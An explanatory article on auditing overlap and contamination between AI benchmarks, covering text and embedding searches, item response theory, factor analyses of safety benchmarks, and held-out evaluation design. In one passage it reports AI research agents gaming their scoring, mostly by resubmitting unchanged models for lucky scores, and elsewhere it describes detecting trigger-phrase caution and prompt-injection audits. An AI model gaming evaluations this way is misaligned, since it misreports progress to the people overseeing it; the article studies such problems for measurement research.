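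*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives an example of a problem that appears in both MATH and MMLU, slightly reworded here: "Multiply 7 by 13. How many even positive integers are smaller than the result?" In this wording, the question has 78 characters and contains seven stretches of 50 characters. An exact copy matches all seven. If someone changes 13 to 15, four stretches no longer match. The share that match falls to three in seven, or 43%, and the question counts as suspicious. If the copy also says "numbers" instead of "integers", none of the stretches match and the question counts as clean, although it is plainly the same problem.

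This method therefore works least well on short questions. Matching a shorter stretch of text would catch more altered copies but also produce more false alarms, since unrelated questions share common phrases. *Infini-gram mini* similarly checks questions and not answers, because an answer may be a single number that appears in many unrelated texts. Published figures are also hard to compare when searches match different lengths of text. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives the example of two well-known searches of training data, for GPT-3 and for the web collection C4, that used different lengths and normalisation.

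Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many reworded copies these methods catch. They searched Olmo 3's training data for passages equivalent in content to test questions, confirmed the matches with a language model, and ran several standard filters on the confirmed pairs. CodeForces contains competition programming problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Filter | Copies caught, CodeForces | Copies caught, MBPP |
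|---|---|---|
| Shared stretch of 50 characters (as for GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared sequence of 13 words (as for GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Full filter used for Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

All the filters together missed about nine in ten of the CodeForces copies and nearly all of the MBPP copies. They would probably miss fewer copies between two benchmarks, because someone who builds a new benchmark from an old one often copies the questions directly, as the BenchHub clusters suggest, while two programmers who explain the same task on the web will use different words. The figures also exclude the easy cases, since the team was looking for copies with different wording.

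A less strict search can find some of the altered copies. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that matches word sequences even when words have been substituted, added or removed. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only this less strict search flagged, and human reviewers confirmed that several were copies in substance. Such a tool would catch the change from "integers" to "numbers", but not a question that someone had rewritten from scratch.

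### Matching embeddings

Embeddings can find questions that have the same meaning in different words, but they also match questions that only share a topic. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the largest city in Australia?" are close in meaning but have different answers. The similarity threshold determines how many of these false matches a maintainer has to read.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched coding problems and found that 60% to 85% of candidates with a similarity above 0.8 were true copies, while almost none of the low-similarity candidates were. They used a different embedding model from BenchHub's, and similarities from different models aren't interchangeable, so a maintainer can't simply adopt 0.8 as the threshold.

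The most similar passage was a true copy for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, but 76% of the problems had at least one copy among the 100 most similar passages in each training dataset. A maintainer who reads only the top match for each question could therefore miss many copies. Comparing two benchmarks involves far fewer candidates than searching a training dataset, so reading the top five or ten matches should be enough in most cases.

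Nobody knows how many copies an embedding search misses, because researchers usually find the copies by embedding search. A maintainer can estimate the miss rate by planting copies. The BenchHub team did something similar to test a filter for people who sample from the collection. They took 7,715 mathematics questions and added one exact copy and five altered copies of each of ten questions, for a total of 60 duplicates. The filter arranged all the questions on a two-dimensional map by their embeddings and sampled evenly across it. Its samples contained at most one duplicate, while random samples of more than 1,250 questions often contained over five.

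That filter spreads out a sample but doesn't list duplicates, so it can't replace an audit. But a maintainer could use the same 60 planted copies to test a search. If the search finds all the exact copies and 40 of the 50 altered ones, it misses about a fifth of such alterations.

### Judging uncertain pairs

The maintainer now has a list of pairs that might be copies and needs a rule for deciding which ones are. A sensible rule is to count two questions as copies if someone who had learned the answer to one could then answer the other without further knowledge. Reworded questions count as copies under this rule, but two questions that ask for different facts about the same historical event do not.

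Near-duplicates with changed numbers are harder to classify. Someone who has memorised that the answer for 7 and 13 is 45 can't use it for 7 and 15, but someone who has seen the worked solution can solve both. A leaked solution would therefore affect both scores, so such pairs count as shared items.

A language model can do the first round of reading. Spiesberger and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge their pairs, and checked its judgements against 190 examples they had labelled themselves. It recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent copies, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't copies. It did worse on pairs of tasks that overlapped only partly, missing 30% of them for CodeForces and 17% for MBPP.

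How much a maintainer can trust such a judge depends on the share of true copies among the pairs it is given. At these rates, if only 50 of 1,000 pairs were true copies, the judge would flag 48 of them and about 52 other pairs, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If an embedding search first selected 1,000 pairs of which 70% were copies, the judge would flag 672 true copies and only about 17 other pairs. The search therefore makes the judge more reliable and cheaper to run, and a person can concentrate on the pairs the judge marked as doubtful.

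### Assigning each shared question to one axis

After finding the questions that two datasets share, the maintainer has to remove each question from all but one of the axes. It usually makes sense to keep it in the smaller dataset. Removing 100 questions from MMLU shrinks it by less than 1%, but removing them from SeaEval could shrink it by more than a third, which would make the score noisier and might change what it measures.

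Copies can also form chains. If a question in MATH has a copy in MMLU, and that copy has a reworded version in a third dataset, all three should go to the same axis, even if the search never matched the first with the third. The maintainer should publish the list of removed questions and also report the score on the full dataset, so that readers can compare the suite's results with those published elsewhere.

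This makes the datasets item-disjoint but not source-disjoint, and training on some questions from a source can substantially raise scores on others from the same source. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the seen and unseen halves. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 points on the unseen half.

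Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, although the comparison for MuSR is weak because the model scored near chance on the related test. If a suite used one half of MuSR for capability and the other for calibration, a leak of either half would probably raise accuracy on both and so change the calibration error. A text search would not reveal the link between the halves, but the record of origins from the first step would.

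### Extra weight in an aggregate index

Shared questions also cause a problem within a single axis. Many suites combine several capability benchmarks into one index, which gives extra weight to any question that appears in two of them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain an extreme version of this. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability estimate for each model. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

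$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program then looks for the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

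If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them as separate benchmarks, every model gets two almost identical scores, so the total contains two almost identical terms instead of one. The estimate of $C_m$ then moves towards the value implied by that benchmark, as if the benchmark had double the weight, even though the questions and the models' answers haven't changed.

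The effect is easier to see in a plain average. If a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 60% on three others, its average is 65%. Splitting the first benchmark in two raises the average to 68%, because that benchmark's share of the weight rises from a quarter to two-fifths.

Reused questions have the same effect on a smaller scale. In an index that averages GSM8K and ToolQA with equal weight, a problem that appears in both counts 1.85 times as much as one that appears only in GSM8K. This hardly matters for the 100 or so problems they share, but it matters for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which share 6,810 of their roughly 19,200 distinct questions (36%). In an equal average of the two benchmarks, the shared questions carry 53% of the weight. The index would unintentionally give extra weight to the MMLU questions that small models found hard, including all the law and history questions in MMLU-Pro.

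Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the model to answers on individual questions instead of average scores. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, because each question would still enter the calculation once. But a question shared by two benchmarks would enter twice unless an audit had identified the copies. The researchers used averages because developers often publish only those. For now, they note, users of their method can choose which benchmarks to include or give some more weight. A maintainer who has the answers to each question can also divide the weight of a shared question between its copies. This removes the double counting from an index without deleting any questions, but it doesn't help when the copies belong to different axes.

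## Finding overlap from how models respond

Two benchmarks can test the same thing without sharing any text, so a search for copied questions can miss the overlap. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the example of a GSM8K problem that asks what percentage of Candy's spools of thread are blue and a MATH problem that asks what percentage of Gina's socks are red. A model solves both by working out a ratio and expressing it as a percentage.

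An auditor can look for this kind of overlap in the models' responses. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, the models that do well on one should also do well on the other. But this is also true of many benchmarks that measure different things, because the strongest models do well on nearly every benchmark.

### Why most benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows how strong this tendency is. It applies principal component analysis, the method behind the capability score in *Safetywashing*, to the data for an index of 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variance. It gives similar positive weights to tests of science, coding, competition mathematics and much else, so it amounts to a score for general capability.

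Epoch AI compared the other components with those of random data of the same shape. Only the second was larger than chance would produce, and only slightly. Models score high on it if they are good at computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the title. The analysis may slightly overstate the first component, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar cases, which smooths out peculiarities.

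A dominant general ability inflates the correlation between any two benchmarks. If general ability explains 80% of the variance between models on each of two benchmarks, and unrelated skills explain the rest, the two scores will correlate at 0.8 even though the benchmarks have nothing else in common.

The partial correlation removes this effect. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between benchmarks A and B, and $r_{AG}$ and $r_{BG}$ are their correlations with a measure of general ability, it is

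$$r_{AB\cdot G} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AG}\,r_{BG}}{\sqrt{1-r_{AG}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{BG}^2}}$$

In the example, $r_{AG}$ and $r_{BG}$ are both the square root of 0.8, so the partial correlation is zero. If the two benchmarks had correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5, and they would share something beyond general ability.

A safety suite needs both the raw and the partial correlation. If a hallucination score correlates with a capability score at 0.9, it adds little new information about how the models rank, even if the partial correlation is zero.

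### Comparing the words that models find hard to predict

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tries three measures of overlap on 32 open models and 89 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are single subjects from MMLU or single tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems.

One measure, semantic overlap, uses only the text. The team joined many questions from each benchmark into one long text, computed an embedding for each text, and took the cosine similarity between pairs of texts. The results mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.4, whether or not the benchmarks were in the same category. This may be partly because the procedure cuts each text off at the embedding model's maximum length, so only the first few questions may affect the score. The BenchHub audit avoided this problem by comparing questions one at a time.

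Performance overlap is the rank correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks. It was high for almost all pairs, and particularly high, around 0.8, for benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format. For example, the ranking of models on MMLU's history questions was closer to their ranking on MMLU's chemistry questions than to their ranking on another history benchmark. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may have seen leaked questions from a whole family at once, or that all these tests draw on common skills such as reading and following instructions.

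The team's own measure relies on perplexity, which indicates how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For a single word, it is one divided by the probability that the model gave to that word, so a word with a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. (Models actually predict tokens, which can be parts of words.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Take about 17 million words from a public collection of training text, each with up to 30 preceding words as context, and record every model's perplexity on each.
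2. For a given benchmark, keep the 1% of words whose perplexity rises most consistently with the models' scores and the 1% for which it falls most consistently.
3. Pick about 30 of these that together predict the scores well, adding one word at a time. They form the benchmark's "signature".
4. To compare two benchmarks, average each model's standardised perplexity over each signature, then compute the rank correlation between the two averages across the models.

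Signature overlap averaged 0.285 between benchmarks meant to test the same function, such as logic or mathematics, and 0.105 between benchmarks for different functions. Mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21, while coding overlapped least with the other functions. Unlike performance overlap, signature overlap barely changed with benchmark family or question format.

Choosing 30 words from about 340,000 candidates to fit 32 scores makes chance matches likely. The coding signature includes the word "evil", from a passage about a raven as a literary symbol. Wu and colleagues checked for overfitting by predicting the scores of models they had left out. The average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for guessing the mean. This is reassuring, although many of the models have close relatives among the other 31. Chance matches would also make signatures less alike, so the low overlap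 between functions may understate what the benchmarks have in common. The functions compared in the study do not include hallucination or calibration.

### Comparing the features that questions activate

*Qwen-Scope* compares what happens inside a model as it reads the questions. The Qwen team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, with at most 50 or 100 active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as Chinese text.

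For each question, the team recorded which features were active at the last token. The features that at least one of a benchmark's questions activates make up its footprint, $F$. The share of benchmark A's footprint that benchmark B covers is

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A|}$$

MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's footprint, while GSM8K covers 10% of MATH's. Both percentages are based on the same set of shared features, so MATH's footprint must be about six times as large.

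The team then checked whether benchmarks with similar footprints also produce similar scores. For each pair of benchmarks, they divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint and compared the result with the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores. Over 28 pairs, the two measures had a correlation of 68.4%.

Some pairs of benchmarks with little feature overlap still had similar scores, and GSM8K's scores resembled those of many other benchmarks. *Qwen-Scope* attributes this to a "rising tide", in which longer training improves a model on everything. When the ordinary correlation between scores was replaced with the partial correlation, using MMLU as the measure of general ability, the link with feature overlap rose from 68.4% to 75.5%, and the rank correlation rose from 60.7% to 71.3%. Both increases fit this explanation, but 28 pairs can come from as few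 as eight benchmarks, so chance could account for much of the change.

Benchmark size also complicates measuring overlap. A large benchmark activates more features whatever it tests, so it can activate many of a small benchmark's features by chance.

The Qwen team suggests that a suite that includes MATH could drop GSM8K. That may be sensible for ranking models by capability, and the method doesn't require running dozens of models on a new benchmark first. But it compares questions rather than scores, so accuracy and calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, which come from the same questions, have identical footprints. A model can nevertheless become better calibrated without getting more answers right.

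### Item response theory

Item response theory works with the answers to individual questions. Psychologists developed it for human tests, and exams such as the GRE use it. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, applied to single items. The model's ability is $\theta_m$, the item's difficulty is $b_j$, and the item's discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes an item with a discrimination of 2 about 88% of the time, and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 about 62% of the time. For a model one unit below the difficulty, the figures are about 12% and 38%. The item with the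 higher discrimination therefore separates the stronger model from the weaker one much better.

A program estimates all these values together from a table of passes and failures, with one row per model and one column per item. To find out whether the items measure more than one ability, it can fit a version with several:

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_{j1}\theta_{m1} + a_{j2}\theta_{m2} + c_j\big)$$

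The constant $c_j$ reflects how easy the item is. An item that depends only on the first ability has an $a_{j2}$ near zero. Nobody has to group the items beforehand, because the program can infer the groups from which models pass which items.

The method assumes that, for a model of given ability, passing one question doesn't affect the chance of passing another. Copied questions violate this assumption, since a model that has memorised the answer to one copy will also pass the other. A large enough cluster of copies can look like a separate ability, so an auditor should remove copies with a text search before fitting the statistical model.

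Item response theory can also help find wrong answer keys, because strong models often do worse than weak ones on items with wrong keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and reports that 95% of its 200 most suspicious examples were mislabelled. It also notes that new benchmarks inherit such errors when they reuse old questions.

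### Two dimensions in sixteen benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the version with several abilities to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure general reasoning and ten belong to a safety suite. Without being given this grouping, the program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly five of the benchmark scores correlate with each dimension.

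| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous technical knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety correlations are negative even for tests that Ai2 considers good measures of safety. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, so a high value on the safety dimension probably means a model is less safe. The size of each correlation therefore matters more than its sign.

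BBQ is in the safety suite, but its scores follow general reasoning ability. One of its questions describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can fail it by losing track of who is who. BBQ and MMLU-Pro scores would therefore tend to rise together, much as TruthfulQA and MMLU scores do. Models with better reasoning tend to score as less safe on WMDP, because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects.

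The analysis also shows differences within benchmarks, which an evaluator would miss by assigning each whole benchmark to an axis. HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests align with safety, but its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, align with it much less. WildJailbreak mixes 2,000 harmful prompts with 250 harmless ones that check for excessive refusal, and the harmless ones tend to align with reasoning.

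Ai2 checked the fitted model by using it to predict answers it had not seen. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. But the average was slightly better for ranking models on new questions, so the fitted model is more useful for understanding a benchmark than for replacing its score.

As Ai2 says, the two dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and they partly reflect its selection of six reasoning tests and ten safety tests. None of the 16 is a dedicated test of hallucination or calibration, so the analysis had little chance of finding a dimension for either.

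### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, included TruthfulQA among eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They tested 192 models and fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, on the 134 models with complete results.

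One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team settled on three:

- Refusal strictness groups three tests of refusing harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB). OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the opposite end.
- Truthfulness groups TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
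- Contextual harm groups AdvBench, which also contains harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a test about health.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging all three would count strictness twice and then partly cancel it. Truthfulness and refusal strictness correlated at only 0.01, so they are good candidates for separate axes, at least in this set of models.

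The evidence is better for the first factor than for the other two, which each rest on only two benchmarks. The third factor's benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are also the only ones the team graded by matching strings of text, while various trained models graded the others. The third factor could therefore partly reflect the grading method, just as sharing a grader can make scores on two factual quizzes correlate. One version of the test for how many factors there are supported only two.

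The name "truthfulness" is also uncertain. The factor oddly includes a test of refusing harmful requests. The suite has no capability benchmark, and TruthfulQA closely followed general capability in *Safetywashing*, so this second factor may partly be capability. In their summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the team say they chose the names by inspecting which benchmarks went together, and that the names need more validation.

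### When the sources for one axis disagree

These audits look for benchmarks that are too similar. An evaluator who builds one axis from several datasets can have the opposite problem, because datasets with the same label may measure different things.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, checked for this before using their data. They wanted to know whether models that process images can predict their own accuracy on different kinds of tasks, and they assembled 13 axes from 19 existing benchmarks. For each axis, they tested whether its sources ranked 27 open models alike:

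1. Compute the correlation between the models' accuracies on each pair of sources.
2. Correct it for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions.
3. Drop the axis if the whole 95% interval for the corrected correlation lies below 0.7.
4. Repeat the check after subtracting each model's average accuracy over all sources.

The usual correction for noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two sources each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.75. Without this correction, an evaluator might reject two good sources only because they were short.

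Step 4 addresses the fact that stronger models tend to score higher across all axes. Across the 11 axes that Kim and Moon eventually scored, the models' overall strength accounted for 36% of the variation in accuracy, differences in difficulty between axes for 44%, and models being unusually good or bad at particular axes for the remaining 20%. On a typical axis, general strength therefore accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation between models, and two sources could agree for that reason alone.

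Seven axes, including counting and visual mathematics, passed both checks. The sources for three others, two on charts and one on spatial relations, agreed at first but not after the subtraction. Kim and Moon still scored these three and an axis with only one source, but did not use them to compare a model's relative strengths. They left one axis unscored because it barely separated the models.

They left the remaining axis, hallucination resistance, unscored because its two sources, HallusionBench and AMBER, disagreed. The axis had 2,064 questions, and the spread between models was five times the standard error of a single model's score, so noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The rule is also lenient, because with 27 models a correlation has to be below roughly 0.45 before its interval excludes 0.7. The disagreement must therefore have been considerable.

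Kim and Moon defined the axis as not claiming things that are absent from an image, including when someone has edited the image or made it misleading. Avoiding such claims about ordinary images may be a separate skill from avoiding them about edited or misleading ones, and a model could have only the first. Results can also diverge between tests for text models. The two HalluLens tests, one on Wikipedia facts and one on invented things, produced almost unrelated rankings of 13 models.

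If an evaluator averages such sources anyway, the weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 90% on source A and 50% on source B, while another scores 60% and 75%. With equal weights, the first model leads by 70% to 67.5%. If source B has three times as many questions and the evaluator pools all the questions, the second model leads by about 71% to 60%. Reporting the two sources separately or defining two narrower axes would be better.

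If each axis has its own questions but only one source for them, evaluators can't tell whether two axes differ because of the properties they measure or because of peculiarities in their sources. With at least two sources per axis, they can make the comparison that Campbell and Fiske formalised, checking whether scores for the same axis correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other axes. If two hallucination datasets correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.8 with the capability score, they provide little support for a separate hallucination axis.

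A second source also helps to detect leaks, much as the private questions of Humanity's Last Exam do.

### Limits of comparing models

Most of these methods need many models, but AI evaluations have thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models, whereas human exams can have thousands of test-takers for a modest number of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how this affects their estimates by dividing the models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%, but estimates for single items are still quite uncertain. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI benchmark data often differ from human testing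 data.

Comparisons between developers need even more models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, groups models by their estimated tendency to refuse, then checks whether one developer's models do unusually well or badly on an item compared with others in the same group. This could reveal items that give one developer an advantage. But the audit requires at least eight models per developer, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had enough.

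All the models in BenchMIRT came out by March 2025, and newer ones may differ in which abilities go together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that new models will need their own calibration.

More importantly, a correlation across models does not show what will happen when someone changes one model. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant capability dimension. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but if a developer added only mathematics training, coding scores should rise in the first case and stay the same in the second. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make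 its models exceptional at mathematics.

Conversely, refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated across models, but instructing one model to be more cautious could still make it refuse more harmful requests and give fewer false answers.

Item response theory offers some help with a single model. Once evaluators know how difficult each item is, they can check whether a model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible for its ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench with prompts that told models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. When they set the test to flag 10% of unaltered models by mistake, it detected 90% of the runs in which the caution applied to one category of harm and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched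 it on.

The test worked less well when a model was cautious on every item, because its answers then looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. The team caught 84% of such runs by comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This roughly matches the distinction between item-specific and general effects, so the same check might help tell leaked answers from a real improvement. It would probably miss a leak that covered the whole benchmark, since the model would look like an ordinary model with higher ability.

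## Testing interventions on benchmarks kept in separate roles

To measure an intervention's effect on a model, researchers have to score the model before and after applying it. But if they keep adjusting the intervention until a benchmark score rises, it may work only on that benchmark. It helps if they give each benchmark a fixed role, using some to adjust the intervention and others only to check the result.

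*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used such a design with AI agents in place of human researchers. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty, in small open models. An agent proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

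### Optimised, held-out and capability benchmarks

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores, but never saw a test question. The evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

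A model that goes from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and nothing on a third averages 50% but scores zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by exploiting one easy benchmark.

The agents never learned which benchmark was held out, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. A held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones, but on different material. For example, a model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because its instructions tell it to. A good fix for the first could fail a test of the second, and that failure would not show whether the fix was too narrow.

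The held-out benchmark also corrects for luck. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the best of 150 scores is partly due to chance. If 150 equally good models were each scored with a random error of about 3 points, the best one would typically look 8 points better than it is. Scoring the winner once on new questions removes that advantage. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

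The team used capability benchmarks to detect methods that make a model safe by making it useless. They used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three benchmarks was entirely below the original model's.

### Results in each role

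On the optimised benchmarks, the best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model for all ten failures.

The team then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so the winners' scores again partly reflected luck. They therefore tested the winners with Petri, which they had not used to make any choice. Petri is an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the target model and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. In three-turn audits, the winning methods lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception and from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

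The audits suggest that the optimised score became less informative near the top of the ranking. Methods from the middle did about as well as the winners, with ratings of 5.4 for deception and 2.5 for prompt injection. A deception method from the bottom had a positive optimised score, but its rating of 8.1 was worse than the untrained model's. The team audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so the shape of the relationship between optimised score and audit rating is uncertain.

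They also tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for. On a second prompt-injection benchmark it closed 2% of the gap, and on a third it widened it by 12%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three groups of agents each optimised a different benchmark. All three groups improved their score on their own benchmark, but on the refusal benchmarks they hadn't used, the average change was within 3 percentage points of zero. A gain on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the underlying failure has become rarer, even if the agents never saw a test question.

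All ten reported methods passed the capability check, but their scores are less reassuring than that suggests. MMLU scores stayed flat or rose for eight methods, but IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the hallucination method. All ten passed because the samples were small. With 200 questions, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points. As Chen and colleagues say, the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. IFEval scores are unlikely to have fallen for all ten methods by chance, though the methods share the same 200 prompts and some share a target model.

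The capability benchmarks weren't hidden from the agents either. The winning deception method included training on instructions that a program can verify, an idea its write-up credits to IFEval. The team's rules allowed this because the method used no IFEval questions. But the method still partly trained the model for what IFEval measures, so the model may have lost more of its ability to follow other kinds of instructions than its IFEval score suggests. A held-out capability benchmark would help to test this.

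### The hallucination and uncertainty datasets

The study treats hallucination and concealing uncertainty as separate failures. It defines hallucination as claims that a provided source does not support, which is narrower than any false claim. Concealing uncertainty means answering confidently instead of signalling what the model doesn't know. One benchmark for this failure measures the calibration error of confidence stated in words. The table shows the datasets for these two failures and for two others whose held-out questions come from a source that the agents also optimised on.

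| Failure | Optimised benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | RAGTruth and a multi-turn variant; two sets from LLM-AggreFact and a multi-turn variant | SummEdits |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench; verbalised calibration error; AbstentionBench | SciQ |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (power and harm scores); InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde; PrivaCI-Bench; PrivacyLens | Part of PrivaCI-Bench on the EU's GDPR |

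For hallucination, the five optimised benchmarks come from two named collections, so they are less varied than one might expect from five benchmarks. The held-out benchmark has a different name and a different task, which is to check whether a summary is consistent with its source.

The team couldn't always find a second benchmark for power seeking and privacy, so it split a single benchmark by game or by regulation instead. This is a stricter test than a random split, because a method can't succeed just by learning the plot of one game. But both parts would still share any habits of MACHIAVELLI's writers and any flaws in its harm labels.

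Some sources are also used for more than one failure. MACHIAVELLI provides the held-out test for reward hacking as well. SciQ, the held-out benchmark for concealing uncertainty, also supplied the training facts for a deception method that a human researcher proposed for comparison. Neither overlap causes a leak in this study, because each failure had its own training runs. But if someone applied that deception method to a model and then tested its calibration on SciQ, the model would already have trained on questions from the same source.

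The list of benchmarks doesn't show which questions came from older collections, so the uncertainty benchmarks may reuse questions from MMLU or GSM8K, which serve as capability tests. An evaluator would have to check this with the kind of search described for BenchHub.

Even with no questions in common, the MMLU score would miss one likely drawback of training a model to admit uncertainty. The evaluator counts whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model can't abstain. The loss of accuracy in the earlier abstention example might not show up at all on a test scored this way.

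The main experiments also can't show whether correcting hallucination changes calibration, because each method targeted one failure and the team used a Llama model for hallucination and an Olmo model for concealing uncertainty. Separate datasets would allow that comparison only if someone scored the same trained model on both.

### Splitting every benchmark 60:40

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, separated their data less strictly. They wanted to restore the safety of open models that other developers had trained further for special tasks. Their method takes the difference between the original model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and uses it to make a small change to the weights of the later versions.

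They scored the result on 15 benchmarks grouped into four axes: safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general capability. They used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to fit the change and the other 40% to score it. Across eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the safety score rose by 8.5 points and the cyber misuse score improved by 2.9 points. The score for avoiding excessive refusal fell by 2.1 points, and general capability didn't change.

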